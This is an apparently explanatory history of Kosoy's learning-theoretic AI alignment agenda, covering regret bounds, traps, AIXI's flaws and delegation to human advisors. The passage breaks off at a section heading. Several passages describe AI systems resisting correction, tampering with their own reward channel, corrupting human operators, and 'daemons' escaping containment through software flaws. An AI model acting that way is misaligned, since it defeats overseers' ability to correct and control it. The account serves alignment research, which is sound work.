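# Development of the learning-theoretic alignment agenda, 2018 to 2025

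## Background: learning theory, ideal agents and the work before 2018

The learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue goals that are good for people. It aims to develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that researchers could use to prove that an AI system is safe. Vanessa Kosoy, who came to alignment from software engineering, started the programme and set out its plan in a 2018 essay. The agenda is named after learning theory, the mathematical study of what a machine can learn and how much data and computation it needs.

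### The case for proof

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that was already working on the dangers of advanced AI before deep learning took off. They worry that a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would, by default, have reason to compete with people and resist correction, even with no malice in its design, because gaining resources and staying switched on help with nearly any goal.

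Soares and Fallenstein argue that building such systems carefully and testing them is not enough. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm could not have found this trick on a simulated board containing only the parts that seemed relevant. A system cleverer than its designers would have many more such tricks open to it, so good behaviour in a test would be weak evidence of how it would behave outside the test. Soares and Fallenstein therefore also want a formal understanding of the problem the system should solve, and of why this particular system solves it. Explaining why the system works has to wait until it exists, but work on understanding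 the problem can start now. They compare that work with computer chess, where nobody can build the full tree of possible games, yet it is hard to justify trust in any practical program without the idea of the tree.

Kosoy makes a similar argument. She told Petillo in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that measurements of existing AI show trends, but that a trend can break when behaviour enters a new regime or engineers switch to a different algorithm, and that nobody can predict the break without a theory. She added that theorists need not wait for data as physicists must, because algorithms are mathematical objects. This second point is weaker, because an algorithm's behaviour depends on the world it runs in. Kosoy grants that some assumptions about the world need empirical input, though she thinks existing science may already supply enough.

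Learning theory attracts Kosoy because it already contains roughly the kind of theorem she needs. A typical one states that a given algorithm will do almost as well, in every environment of some class, as if it had known the environment from the start. If the algorithm's measure of success matches what people want, such a theorem is to some extent a safety guarantee, but meeting that condition takes a great deal of work. Mathematicians also have no theory that explains why deep neural networks learn as well as they do, although they have a solid one for older methods such as support vector machines. Kosoy hopes that others will develop the missing theory and that it will then fit into hers.

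### Regret, and a trap with two buttons

Most of what follows uses the reinforcement learning setting, in which an agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. A policy is a rule that picks each action based on the history so far. The agent does not know which environment it is in, but it has a set of hypotheses. A Bayesian agent also has a prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight before the agent has observed anything. After each observation, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

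Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than the best policy for its environment would have got, because the agent had to learn. A regret bound is a theorem that limits regret for every environment in a stated class. Even a good learner has some regret, because it has to find out what its environment is like. A bound is useful if it implies that regret grows more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

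Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons at each of a thousand steps. In environment X, button A always gives a reward of 1 and button B always gives 0. In environment Y, the rewards are swapped. A sensible policy is to try A first, then stay with it if it gives a reward and otherwise switch permanently to B. This policy loses no reward in X and one unit in Y, so its average regret per step is at most one thousandth, and the class made up of X and Y is easy to learn.

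In a variant of this example, the first press is final. In X, pressing A brings a reward of 1 at every later step and pressing B brings 0; in Y the reverse holds. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, must press one of the buttons, and presses A with probability p. The best policy for X earns 1 per step, while this agent earns p on average, so its normalized regret (the fraction of the best attainable reward that it loses) is 1 − p. In Y its normalized regret is p. The larger of the two is smallest at p = 1/2, where both equal 1/2. No policy has a lower worst-case regret, however long the agent runs, because the agent gets no information until after the one decision that affects its reward.

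A trap is an irreversible transition after which good performance is no longer possible. Learning theorists mostly assume that there are no traps. As Kosoy remarked in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, guarantees in the field usually require an environment in which no mistake is permanent. This assumption is harmless for a video game that can be restarted but awkward for alignment, because the mistakes that people fear most from advanced AI are permanent.

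A prior does not remove the difficulty. Suppose the agent initially assigns probability 0.9 to X. Pressing A is then its best choice, with an expected loss of only a tenth of the attainable reward. But if the environment is Y, the agent loses all of it. Being optimal on average over one's own hypotheses is a much weaker property than having a regret bound, which must hold in each environment separately.

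### AIXI and the size of the world

The best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, and Kosoy's programme starts from its defects. AIXI is a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be generating its observations and rewards. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the formula, which works roughly as follows. A program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^−ℓ, so a program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. This is a precise version of Occam's razor, and the resulting prior is named after Ray Solomonoff. AIXI discards the programs that conflict with its history and averages over the rest to calculate the expected total reward of each possible action, assuming it will keep choosing well afterwards. It then takes the action with the highest expected total.

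No computer can run Hutter's model, because some of the programs it includes never halt and no general procedure can tell which. The model matters as a standard of comparison, like the full game tree in chess, but it has other faults in that role that more computing power would not fix.

Traps are one of them. Both two-button environments are simple programs, so AIXI's hypotheses include X and Y, and by the argument above, no agent can have a useful regret bound over a class that contains both. Which button AIXI would press depends on which program is slightly shorter in the programming language its designer chose. Demski and Garrabrant cite an optimality result for a variant of AIXI that randomizes its actions. The result covers every environment that a computer with access to random bits could simulate, but it compares the agent, in the long run, with the best policy available from its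 situation at that point. Every policy earns nothing after the wrong button, so an agent in the trap still counts as optimal.

Another problem concerns realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and has positive weight in the prior. Without realizability, a Bayesian agent's total prediction loss still cannot exceed that of any single hypothesis by more than a fixed amount, which depends on the hypothesis's prior weight. If a hypothesis starts with weight 1/1024, the agent's total loss, measured in bits, exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most ten, however long the sequence runs. Most other desirable properties can fail. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever and its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability.

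The assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses normally fails when the agent is part of the world, a situation called nonrealizability. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent itself, while the real world contains the agent and much else. The mismatch is especially clear for AIXI, which is uncomputable but has only computable hypotheses, so it cannot represent a world containing a second AIXI.

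AIXI would also be unsafe, even if it could be built. Its reward depends only on what it observes, and Soares and Fallenstein expect agents that score well on such a measure to seize control of their own observation channel. Kosoy told Petillo that someone would first have to give it the right goal, which she called "a very non-trivial problem".

### MIRI's agenda

MIRI's researchers had been working on the same defects with different methods. Soares and Fallenstein sorted the research problems into three groups: agents that reliably pursue the goals they have, agents that tolerate their programmers' errors, and ways to specify good goals. Most of the problems they thought tractable were in the first group.

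One was logical uncertainty. Suppose a box contains an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Under standard probability theory, a reasoner can be unsure which machine is in the box, but one who knows the machine exactly must also know where the ball will come out, since that follows from the design. Real reasoners routinely know such facts without knowing what follows from them, because working out the consequences takes more effort than they can spare.

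Another problem was decision theory. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do) against an exact copy of itself. If the agent uses the usual causal reasoning, it treats its copy's choice as fixed and chooses betrayal. But the two programs are identical and must choose alike, so the agent should count mutual cooperation as the result of its own cooperation. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a general account of "what would happen if I did this" that gets such cases right. They also wanted to know how an agent could trust a successor smarter than itself, and what learning from experience means for an agent that is part of the environment it studies. Demski and Garrabrant later gathered most of these puzzles under the name "embedded agency".

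In its review of 2015, MIRI (2016) reported more progress than it had expected on logical uncertainty and on learning by embedded agents, modest progress in decision theory, and less than expected on error tolerance. In its August 2016 newsletter, MIRI (2016) said that half of its research team would move to a new agenda on the safety of advanced machine-learning systems and the other half would stay with the older problems.

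### Kosoy's route into the field

Kosoy has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and once planned to become a theoretical physicist, but went into industry instead. She worked on algorithms, mostly for computer vision, led teams, consulted and ran a startup. She told Petillo that her change of direction began when she came across papers by Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber on general AI. She liked the mathematics, and it led her to LessWrong, the web forum where people around MIRI discussed the risks of AI. The argument that AI is dangerous convinced her because it still held when written as formulas. If an agent is modeled as an optimizer and its values as a utility function, nothing in the mathematics makes a capable optimizer care about human beings.

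Kosoy first did this work in her spare time. In a 2021 introduction, Filan dated its start to about five years earlier, but it must have begun somewhat before that, since she was posting technical results by 30 September 2015 (Kosoy 2015). She also attended workshops at MIRI, which during 2015 turned its research associates from mostly unpaid collaborators into paid ones. In a review, MIRI named her as one of seven associates and described her research as "a large separate corpus of work on logical uncertainty". She has since returned to university. By May 2026 her forum profile listed her as a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, with her thesis and her alignment research as the same project.

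That early corpus became *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*. When MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced it on the last day of 2016, Kosoy was the only named author. The revision of June 2019 adds Alexander Appel, who later worked with her on much of the agenda. Kosoy and Appel (2016) open with an example in which a car passes with the number 7614829 on its plate, and a friend offers ten to one that the number is composite. Nobody present can factor it in their head, but they can estimate the probability that it is prime. About 6% of numbers near that size are prime, and this one is easily seen to be odd and divisible by neither 3 nor 5. Adjusting for those three facts multiplies the 6% by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, which gives a probability of about 22% (nearer 24% without the rounding). At ten to one the bet is worth taking, although it loses because 7614829 is 271 times 28099.

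Kosoy and Appel treat a probability such as the 22% as an approximate answer from a reasoner with limited computing time. Without that limit the 22% would make no sense, because the number is either prime or not and the plate already contains all the information needed to tell. For a given family of yes-or-no questions and a way of drawing them at random, an optimal polynomial-time estimator is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem) and whose mean squared error no other such algorithm can beat by more than a negligible amount. These estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under suitable conditions they are well calibrated, add up for events that exclude one another, and multiply for events that are independent in the right sense.

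It is harder to show that such estimators exist. Kosoy and Appel prove that there is one for every family of questions if an algorithm may use a short string of free hints for each problem size, but this is close to cheating, because the hint can just be the best short program. Their more interesting theorem does not require hints, and applies when one can efficiently generate random practice questions along with estimates of the answers that are right on average. The estimator then tries all short programs on the practice questions and uses whichever did best. This turns a question about logic into one about learning from examples, an approach Kosoy continued in later work.

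This approach differed from the main line of work among Kosoy's colleagues at MIRI, which assigned probabilities to sentences of formal logic and led to Scott Garrabrant's logical inductors. Kosoy and Appel object that a bet on "7614829 is prime" can be settled in a known amount of time, while a bet on "there are no odd perfect numbers" might never be settled, so it is much less clear what a probability for the second would mean. But their approach is narrow, because an estimator handles only whole families of similar questions, not isolated ones.

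Her next project dealt with nonrealizability and borrowed from Garrabrant. In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) considers a forecaster who watches an endless sequence of observations that is too complex to describe in full but may have some simple features. For example, every second bit in a string might copy the one before it, while the other bits follow no pattern the forecaster could ever find. No hypothesis about the whole string will be correct, but a good forecaster should still learn the copying. An incomplete model is a hypothesis that specifies only features like this one, and Kosoy represents it as the set of all probability distributions with the feature. She proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions almost surely converge to every model on the list that is true.

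The proof treats forecasts as prices in a betting market. The forecaster sets the prices so that the gamblers betting against it cannot make a net profit as a group, so no single gambler can win more than a limited amount. For each incomplete model, Kosoy constructs gamblers who would win without limit if the model were true and the forecasts kept violating it. Because their winnings are limited, the forecasts' violations of a true model must die away. Kosoy adapted the market from logical inductors, replacing the sentences of logic with sequences of observations.

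The theorem is still a modest step towards safe agents. It gives no rate of convergence and ignores computing time, and because its forecaster only observes and predicts, it does not cover actions or traps. But it showed that a learner can have a guarantee in a world too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe completely, and the 2018 agenda needed such a guarantee for agents that act.

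### What the evidence can show

There are four kinds of evidence about how the programme developed after that. Kosoy's essays and interviews show what she intended and when her priorities changed, but they are not evidence that her plan will work. Theorems are the most solid evidence, but each holds within a model, and its proof does not show that a real AI system resembles that model. Records of grants, posts and students show how much money and labour went into the programme. Reviews by other researchers show their opinions, and much of the argument over the agenda's worth has rested on opinion because the agenda has not yet produced an AI system that anyone could test.

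## The 2018 outline: aims, parts and order of work

Kosoy wrote the agenda's first full outline, *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*, for the AI Alignment Prize, a competition funded by the researcher Paul Christiano. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) received entries from 12 participants in that round and awarded Kosoy the first prize of $7,500. They found the essay much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic, and thought it explained her choice of problems concretely enough to allow productive disagreement. Kosoy later said that without the prize she would probably not have written it, or only much later, because she dislikes publishing anything without a non-trivial theorem. The essay is a plan and proves nothing new. She expected its list of problems to change as work went on, but thought its general principles had a good chance of surviving.

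### Premises

Kosoy treats alignment as one part of a general theory of intelligence. She defines intelligence as an agent's ability to make choices that effectively promote its goals in an environment it does not fully know. Alignment researchers worry about agents with this ability, so she sees no point in arguing over other meanings of the word. She conjectures that "natural concepts" have useful mathematical theories, and she counts intelligence as one, partly because it does so much to determine how the physical universe develops. She supports the conjecture with the record of natural and computer science. She grants that many other things have no such theory, such as Rococo architecture and the shape of Africa's coastline.

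Kosoy extends the conjecture to values. People are not perfectly rational, so it is unclear in what sense they maximize any utility function. She thinks a simple theory of imperfect rationality would determine a person's values once it is clear what counts as a person. Some vagueness would remain, as it does for the sun's centre of mass, which depends on exactly which particles belong to the sun but is definite enough for astronomers. She argues that the idea of values cannot be peculiar to humans, since we can imagine aliens with their own alignment problem, and that anyone who denies values altogether has no reason to prevent a catastrophe. A more moderate sceptic could accept both arguments and still doubt that a simple theory could recover people's values.

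Kosoy's second premise is that research should start with desiderata, the properties that an intelligent or aligned agent should have, and look for algorithms afterwards. In her essay, an algorithm mostly serves to prove that some agent can have a property, and she is willing to discard it after that. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* contrasts this with the common "algorithms-first" strategy, in which a researcher picks an algorithm that might plausibly scale up to general AI and tries to make it safe. Its author works that way, starting from the learning algorithms of the human brain. Kosoy's approach carries the risk that the algorithms people actually build may never have the properties she has studied. An algorithms-first researcher instead risks working on an algorithm that people don't end up using for general AI.

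Kosoy also wants researchers to judge solutions by their formal properties. She wants every mathematical assumption to be either proved or at least as well supported by evidence as the well-known conjectures of complexity theory. Her reasons are that humanity may get only one attempt, that evidence from weaker systems is hard to extrapolate without a theory, and that the stakes are enormous. The research would eventually produce a quantitative risk assessment, with estimates such as the probability that a given AI is misaligned.

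She does not expect complete rigour. Some numbers in the assessment would have to come from neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics or experiments with weak AI, with cautious margins of error. Designers could use heuristics, but only if their failure would leave the AI too weak to take off and would not make it unaligned. Designers should also test the system as much as they can, as an extra layer of defence.

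Many of the problems are philosophical, so no experiment can settle whether a model of a concept such as "values" is the right one. Kosoy proposes to imitate science by preferring simple theories that fit intuition where intuition seems reliable, then trying them on new cases. The first models will be grossly oversimplified, and later ones should remove the false assumptions one at a time. This makes the early theorems hard for outsiders to assess, because Kosoy has already conceded the objection that the models are unrealistic.

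### Guarantees about a reward the agent cannot see

A regret bound is a safety guarantee only if the reward in it measures what people want. But nobody can write that reward down, and an agent that receives it as a signal has a motive to tamper with the signal. Kosoy answers that the reward in a theorem can be any mathematical function. The agent need not observe this function and can have hypotheses about it, as it does about other unknowns.

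Suppose a machine serves a user tea or coffee 10,000 times. The drink the user prefers is worth 1 and the other 0, but the machine doesn't receive these values as input. Its only prior information is that the user, left alone, picks the preferred drink three times out of four. The machine lets the user choose for the first hundred rounds, then always serves the drink the user chose more often. The expected loss during the first hundred rounds is 25. The chance that the user chose the wrong drink more often is less than one in a million, so the later rounds add almost nothing to the expected loss, which totals about a quarter of one percent of the attainable reward. Because this holds whether the user prefers tea or coffee, it is a regret bound with respect to the user's true preference.

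The machine's safety depends entirely on the assumption about the user. If people picked the wrong drink three times out of four, the same machine would confidently serve the wrong one forever. Kosoy already had theorems of this kind for delegative reinforcement learning (DRL), in which the agent may hand control to a human advisor, and for a variant in which the agent must also infer the reward from the advisor's behaviour. The variant assumes that the advisor's most likely action at every step is the best one, which is a strong assumption to make about a human.

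### Four faults in AIXI

Kosoy works toward a definition of intelligence by considering the defects of AIXI, and her essay lists four. One is the problem of traps, which prevent any agent from having a useful regret bound over all computable environments.

The next is Cartesian duality. AIXI reasons as if the world could affect its observations but not the program it is running, whereas someone could break into a robot's computer and change the software. Kosoy connects this to traps. From the agent's point of view, being destroyed or reprogrammed means entering a state it can never leave, and the reward of that state should be the expected value of the universe continuing without it. But the agent cannot learn about such states from experience, because it cannot return from the first one it enters.

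Kosoy called the third fault irreflexivity. It is very close to nonrealizability, where the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. She thought that solving irreflexivity would require incomplete models.

The last fault is a group of decision-theoretic paradoxes, the best known of which is Newcomb's problem. A very good predictor, usually called Omega, offers a player two boxes. One visibly holds a thousand dollars. The other holds a million if Omega predicted that the player would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. An agent that reasons causally takes both, since its choice cannot change what is already inside, and so it usually finds the second box empty. AIXI seems to be such an agent. Kosoy points out that if AIXI plays the game many times, it will notice that the money appears whenever it takes one box, and will learn to take one, because what it learns to treat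 as causes need not be physical causes. She therefore suspected that these paradoxes would mostly disappear once the other faults were fixed. Her argument works better for repeated games than for the single choice that philosophers usually discuss. Even in the repeated game, the agent cannot model an Omega that it is unable to simulate unless irreflexivity is solved.

### Universal reinforcement learning

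The research programme has four parts, and the other three depend on universal reinforcement learning. Its goal was to find regret bounds, or similar guarantees, strong and general enough to serve as a definition of general intelligence.

In the key step, which concerned irreflexivity, Kosoy proposed extending her incomplete models from forecasting to action. The agent would judge each policy by the worst result it could have in any environment the model allows. Her two tests for such a theory were whether agents built on it would behave sensibly in games against one another and whether it could handle puzzles like Newcomb's.

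Kosoy next discussed traps, which DRL helps an agent avoid because an advisor who already knows the dangers can pass that knowledge on, as a parent does to a child. But she saw that this doesn't explain how humanity as a whole, if it counts as one agent, avoided traps without an advisor. Her tentative explanation led to the longest argument in the comments.

She also wanted regret bounds that exploit hierarchies in the world. Processes differ greatly in speed and scale, and some knowledge is more general, so an agent can learn what kind of environment it is in before it learns the details. People could study large objects without knowing string theory, and she doubted that physics would have got far otherwise. Most known regret bounds describe trial and error, and become informative only after many times the period the environment takes to reset or forget its past. If a plan's consequences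 take a year to appear, such a bound guarantees little for decades. A superintelligence carrying out a decisive plan would have to succeed at the first attempt, and Kosoy hoped that exploiting hierarchies would yield bounds that allow for this.

Finally, Kosoy said the theory needed a prior that ranks hypotheses by simplicity, keeps a weaker form of the Solomonoff prior's universality, and permits a good regret bound with an algorithm that a computer could run. These requirements are hard to meet together, because a prior broad enough to be universal includes environments where learning is slow or impossible.

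### Learning what people value

The second part was meant to deliver value learning protocols, which are ways for an AI to learn what a person or group wants. People can state their values formally, for instance by writing a utility function or issuing rewards by hand. They can also describe their values in ordinary language or demonstrate them by acting while the AI watches. Kosoy adds, mainly as a thought experiment, that an AI could work out a person's values from a complete specification of their brain.

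Rewards issued by hand are hard to get right, give little information about goals far in the future, and become meaningless if the AI corrupts the person or the channel. Kosoy thought they might be enough for limited tasks, such as putting a strawberry on a plate. Demonstration fails when the person lacks skill. Suppose someone offers Kosoy a game of chess against Garry Kasparov in which the loser pays the winner $100. She refuses because she would lose. An AI that could beat Kasparov sees the refusal but cannot tell whether she fears losing, does not want money, or thinks there is something wrong with chess. People can often recognize a good outcome that they could not bring about, just as checking a solution is generally much easier than finding one.

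Her proposed remedy, Learning By Teaching, lets the human learn from the AI. An advisor gives advice to an operator, who acts on the world. The AI can leave the two alone, take the advisor's place, or take the operator's. Suppose the task is to find a matching between two networks, which the operator often can't do unaided. The AI guesses what the task might be, offers an answer for each guess, and sees which answer the operator accepts. It thus learns the goal from someone who could not reliably achieve it. Bad advice could permanently corrupt the operator, so the AI has to learn from the two people which advice is safe.

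The protocol led Kosoy to a theory of imperfect rationality in which an agent still has definite values despite three flaws. It may be unable to model some things, it may act with random noise, and certain events may corrupt it, provided that this rarely happens when it is left to itself. Because the frequency of corruption depends on the agent's surroundings, she concluded that a person's values lie partly outside the brain. Aliens who received a copy of a human brain but knew nothing of our universe could not work out what its owner valued. She thought this theory "might already be close to capturing all the nuances of human irrationality", but the essay does not test it against findings from psychology.

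Jessica Taylor objected in the comments that an advisor who behaves sensibly alone may not do so after an AI has been at work. For example, an AI might be halfway through a plan for a nuclear reactor when it hands over to an advisor who does not understand reactors. Kosoy agreed that the problem was real and added a reply to the essay. She proposed that the advisor keep a diary of the reasoning behind each action, which an AI imitating the advisor would then have to do too. Taylor thought this was just transparency under another name. Kosoy agreed, but answered that transparency here follows from the learning setup, so nobody has to engineer it separately. She had not analysed the idea formally.

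### Daemons and self-improvement

The third part, "taming daemons", concerns hostile agents that arise inside the AI's own reasoning. An AI that considers many hypotheses in detail may simulate intelligent beings, and these may influence what it does. Kosoy wanted to define the problem formally and prove guarantees against it.

Kosoy separates two kinds of attack. In the first, a Cartesian daemon acts through the AI's proper outputs while the software runs as designed. In an example she takes from Christiano, a malign superintelligence called Mu, somewhere in the multiverse, simulates the AI's environment so closely that the AI cannot tell whether it is on Earth or in the simulation. Mu makes the simulation diverge from Earth at a crucial moment, and the AI, expecting the divergence, does something harmful beforehand. Kosoy argues that ordinary regret bounds cover this case. A DRL agent will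 consult its advisor exactly when the difference between Earth and the simulation matters, see the advisor behave as people on Earth do, and drop the Mu hypothesis. She concedes that this may fail if Mu makes its simulation overwhelmingly more probable than Earth, so the defence depends on a well-chosen prior, which nobody yet had.

A non-Cartesian daemon escapes through a flaw in the software or a physical side effect of the computation. In theory, designers could stop it by running the AI inside homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it, and keeping the key far away. But this makes computation much slower, and a safe AI may not protect anyone if its unsafe competitors run far faster. Kosoy instead proposed verifying a detailed model of the software, hardware and immediate surroundings, then showing that an aligned AI would defeat whatever little leaked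 out. She did not know what form the argument for this second step would take.

The fourth part, with the lowest stated priority, was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself better at improving itself. Kosoy wrote that the idea had "little rigorous support" and that the first general AI might not work that way. She wanted a formal account of it and offered some starting points. A bad self-modification is a trap, so the AI could propose changes and leave their approval to the advisor. An agent that starts with a nearly optimal learning algorithm might improve mainly by fitting that algorithm to its hardware. Each gain would speed up the next, up to the limit of the best possible implementation. The open question was whether growth could be exponential for a while before it reached that limit.

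### The order of work

Within each part, Kosoy ranked information-theoretic analysis first. This analysis examines how well an agent can do with the data it gets, assuming unlimited computation. Results about computation came afterwards, in two grades.

Vanessa Kosoy calls an algorithm "weakly feasible" if its running time grows polynomially with the number of hypotheses, or exponentially with the length of the correct one. These are nearly the same condition, because there are 2^ℓ strings of ℓ bits. Searching all 20-bit descriptions means checking about a million candidates, which is easy, but there are more 300-bit descriptions than atoms in the observable universe. A "strongly feasible" algorithm runs in polynomial time on the whole space of hypotheses, without checking them one by one. In 2018 theorists could guarantee this only in narrow settings, such as environments with few states.

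Deep learning falls between the two. Finding the exact neural network that fits some data is intractable in general, yet engineers routinely train large networks successfully. Kosoy thought explaining this success would probably help alignment but gave it low priority, since many academics were already working on it. She could develop her own theory on the assumption that similar "miracles" would be available when needed.

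The order makes sense because if no agent can satisfy a guarantee even with unlimited computation, there is no point in looking for a fast one that does. It also meant that for years the agenda's theorems would mostly describe agents that nobody could run. Work on computation could not wait entirely, however, because the choice of hypotheses already depends on it. Even a weakly feasible agent cannot use a list of hypotheses that contains programs that take forever to run.

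### The dispute over a simple core

The essay tentatively suggests that simple mathematical principles might be enough to build strong AI. Kosoy's evidence is that humans evolved in one environment and later solved problems in very different ones. A commenter found this baffling, objecting that the human brain looks like exactly the pile of heuristics she was arguing against. Kosoy replied that evolution certainly worked by trial and error, but might have found a simple core, badly implemented and surrounded by "legacy code".

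She then set out two positions. On View A, there is a simple algorithm that solves any problem in some very broad domain. On View B, intelligence is a large collection of unrelated algorithms, each suited to its own problem. Suppose trial and error produces something that solves a limited set of problems. If View B is right, it should solve other problems only by a fluke. If View A is right, the search has a fair chance of finding the general algorithm, because simple algorithms turn up early. Our ancestors did not evolve to land on the moon, so the moon landing should surprise someone who holds View B.

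Another commenter rejected both views and suggested that intelligence might consist of many innovations, each of which helps a little with a fairly broad range of tasks. The commenter compared this to the human body, which has no simple core but has many features that are useful for all sorts of physical work. Kosoy answered that the body does have a core, made up of a spine, jointed limbs and fingers, and that the rest is refinement. She granted that this intermediate view was plausible, but argued that only a few of the innovations would matter if one measures performance roughly, ignoring polynomial factors in running time and logarithmic factors in regret.

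The moon landing counts against View B in its pure form, but it does not favour View A over the intermediate view, which also predicts broad competence. Kosoy's last reply has a drawback, because a polynomial factor can be the difference between an AI that finishes in an hour and one that takes a century, and elsewhere in the essay she worries about safe systems that are too slow to compete. The dispute matters less than its length suggests, because she was more confident that intelligence has a mathematical theory than that it has a simple algorithm, and she expected the theory to show whether such an algorithm exists.

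### The dispute over a favourable world

Kosoy tentatively suggested that humanity avoids traps because it lives in a fairly forgiving environment and to some extent knows this. One person or a small group can hardly ruin everyone, and large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual thing at once. History is then like a game in which each life is a round and later players inherit what earlier ones learned. She noted that this is not encouraging about AI, which might let a small group do what no small group could before.

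A commenter replied that people avoid disasters by thinking. Nobody learned the effects of nuclear war by trial and error, and the ban on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, took scientific knowledge that no one could have gathered alone in a lifetime. Kosoy answered that she wanted to describe the kind of world in which an agent can learn enough to recognize a trap before reaching it, and had never meant blind trial and error. In her account, evolution explored one layer of the world, humanity inherited the results and explored the next, and each stage was safe because of what the earlier ones had learned.

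The commenter doubted that our world is like that and proposed giving up regret bounds for decisions of this size. In posterior sampling, a standard method, the agent repeatedly draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent that gives a 5% chance to nuclear war being beneficial would therefore have a 5% chance of starting one at each draw, and about a 64% chance over twenty draws if its beliefs didn't change. The commenter preferred something closer to AIXI, which weighs all its hypotheses together and relies on having a good prior.

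Kosoy objected that such agents suffer from "Bayesian paranoia". If an agent gives enough weight to the hypothesis that raising its left arm will send it to hell, it never raises the arm, so it never learns whether the hypothesis is true. The scientists who first experimented with electricity could not prove that their experiments would not destroy the world, but they were right to go ahead. She concluded that rationality includes some optimism, and sketched a prior that gives extra weight to environments in which learning goes well. The commenter considered this a hack, like assuming that objects end up lower than expected instead of having a theory of gravity.

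By the end, Kosoy and the commenter were closer to agreement. The commenter agreed that there needs to be an explanation for why any simple prior works well in our universe for an agent with limited computing power, and listed some features of the physical world that might help explain it, such as the tendency of effects to stay local and die out. Kosoy thought these largely meant that the world is effectively reversible for humanity as long as nobody disturbs it too much. A powerful AI is the most obvious thing that might, so the assumption is least secure in the case that alignment most needs it to cover.

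She also raised a difficulty with the notion of a trap. Suppose again that one of two buttons is good and the other disastrous, with no way to tell which is which. If there are two possible environments, which differ in which button is good, the agent faces a trap. If instead there is a single environment in which a fair coin decides which button is good, no policy can do better than even odds, so every policy has zero regret and by definition there is no trap. The agent faces the same danger in both cases, but the definition covers it only when the agent is uncertain which environment it is in, not when the chance is part of the environment.

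Kosoy wrote that the question needed a lot more thought, and she closed the essay by inviting other researchers to take up any part of the agenda. According to a later comment on her restatement, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), there were still more problems ready to be worked on than people able to work on them. Traps were among these problems. When ALTER, an organization that hires researchers for the agenda, offered $50,000 for the best contribution submitted before October 2023, its list of topics included a theory of reinforcement learning with traps.

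## Delegation to a human advisor: the first safety theorems, 2017 to 2019

Delegative reinforcement learning (DRL) was Kosoy's first attempt to prove that an agent can learn safely in a world with traps. She began it in 2017 and turned the main result into a paper. MIRI announced the paper in April 2019, two weeks before she was due to present it at a workshop on safe machine learning.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) begins with the two usual ways of dealing with traps. Some theorists assume there are none. Others divide time into episodes and judge each episode by what was still possible when it began, so an agent that ruined itself in the first episode can have low regret in all the others. Algorithms built to this standard for broad classes of environments explore at random and eventually enter every trap they meet. This makes them unsuitable for learning surgery or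 flying a spaceship, unless they can learn in a simulation instead. The agent needs prior knowledge, which people who can do the task already have, but much of it is intuitive and hard to express mathematically. Kosoy therefore lets the agent consult a human advisor. Others had tried this, but as far as she knew, nobody had proved a regret bound for it.

### How the agent decides when to ask

In each round the agent sees which state the world is in, then either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the advisor chooses an action, and the agent sees the choice and the state that follows. An action must have exactly the same effect whether the advisor or the agent takes it. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* illustrates how restrictive this is. A person and an AI taking turns at one keyboard fit the model, but a person and a robot making onion soup together do not, because they have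 different arms and move at the same time.

Kosoy calls an advisor "sane" if it meets two conditions in every state. It never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, so it never enters a trap. It also takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than some fixed ε.

The agent starts with a finite list of N equally likely hypotheses. Each pairs a guess about how the world responds to actions with a guess about how the advisor behaves, and the advisor must be sane in that world. The agent uses posterior sampling, so every T rounds it draws a new hypothesis to follow. It takes an action only if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis the agent still holds, since a sane advisor would never do anything fatal. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

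After each round the agent updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. Without this threshold, a hypothesis with a one-in-a-billion chance of being true could keep the agent delegating for a very long time. If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, it spends the rest of the interval on actions that are safe under all the remaining hypotheses, and delegates when no such action exists.

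In the example of the two buttons, where the first press is final, the agent has two hypotheses: environment X with an advisor who never presses B, and environment Y with an advisor who never presses A. Neither button is safe under both hypotheses, so the agent delegates. The advisor presses A in X and B in Y, so the agent collects the full reward either way, and its worst-case regret falls from one half to zero. In the paper's version, the agent can press the good button repeatedly, and it learns from a single delegation which one to press from then on.

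An agent on its own still faces the old impossibility. Delegation avoids it because the advisor already knows which button is good, and the agent can use that knowledge before anything irreversible happens. Suppose we add a third hypothesis, in which the environment is Y but the advisor mistakenly presses A. The agent cannot distinguish this from X until the fatal press, and no policy can do well in both. Kosoy's theorem assumes that the advisor does not make this mistake.

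### The theorem and its rate

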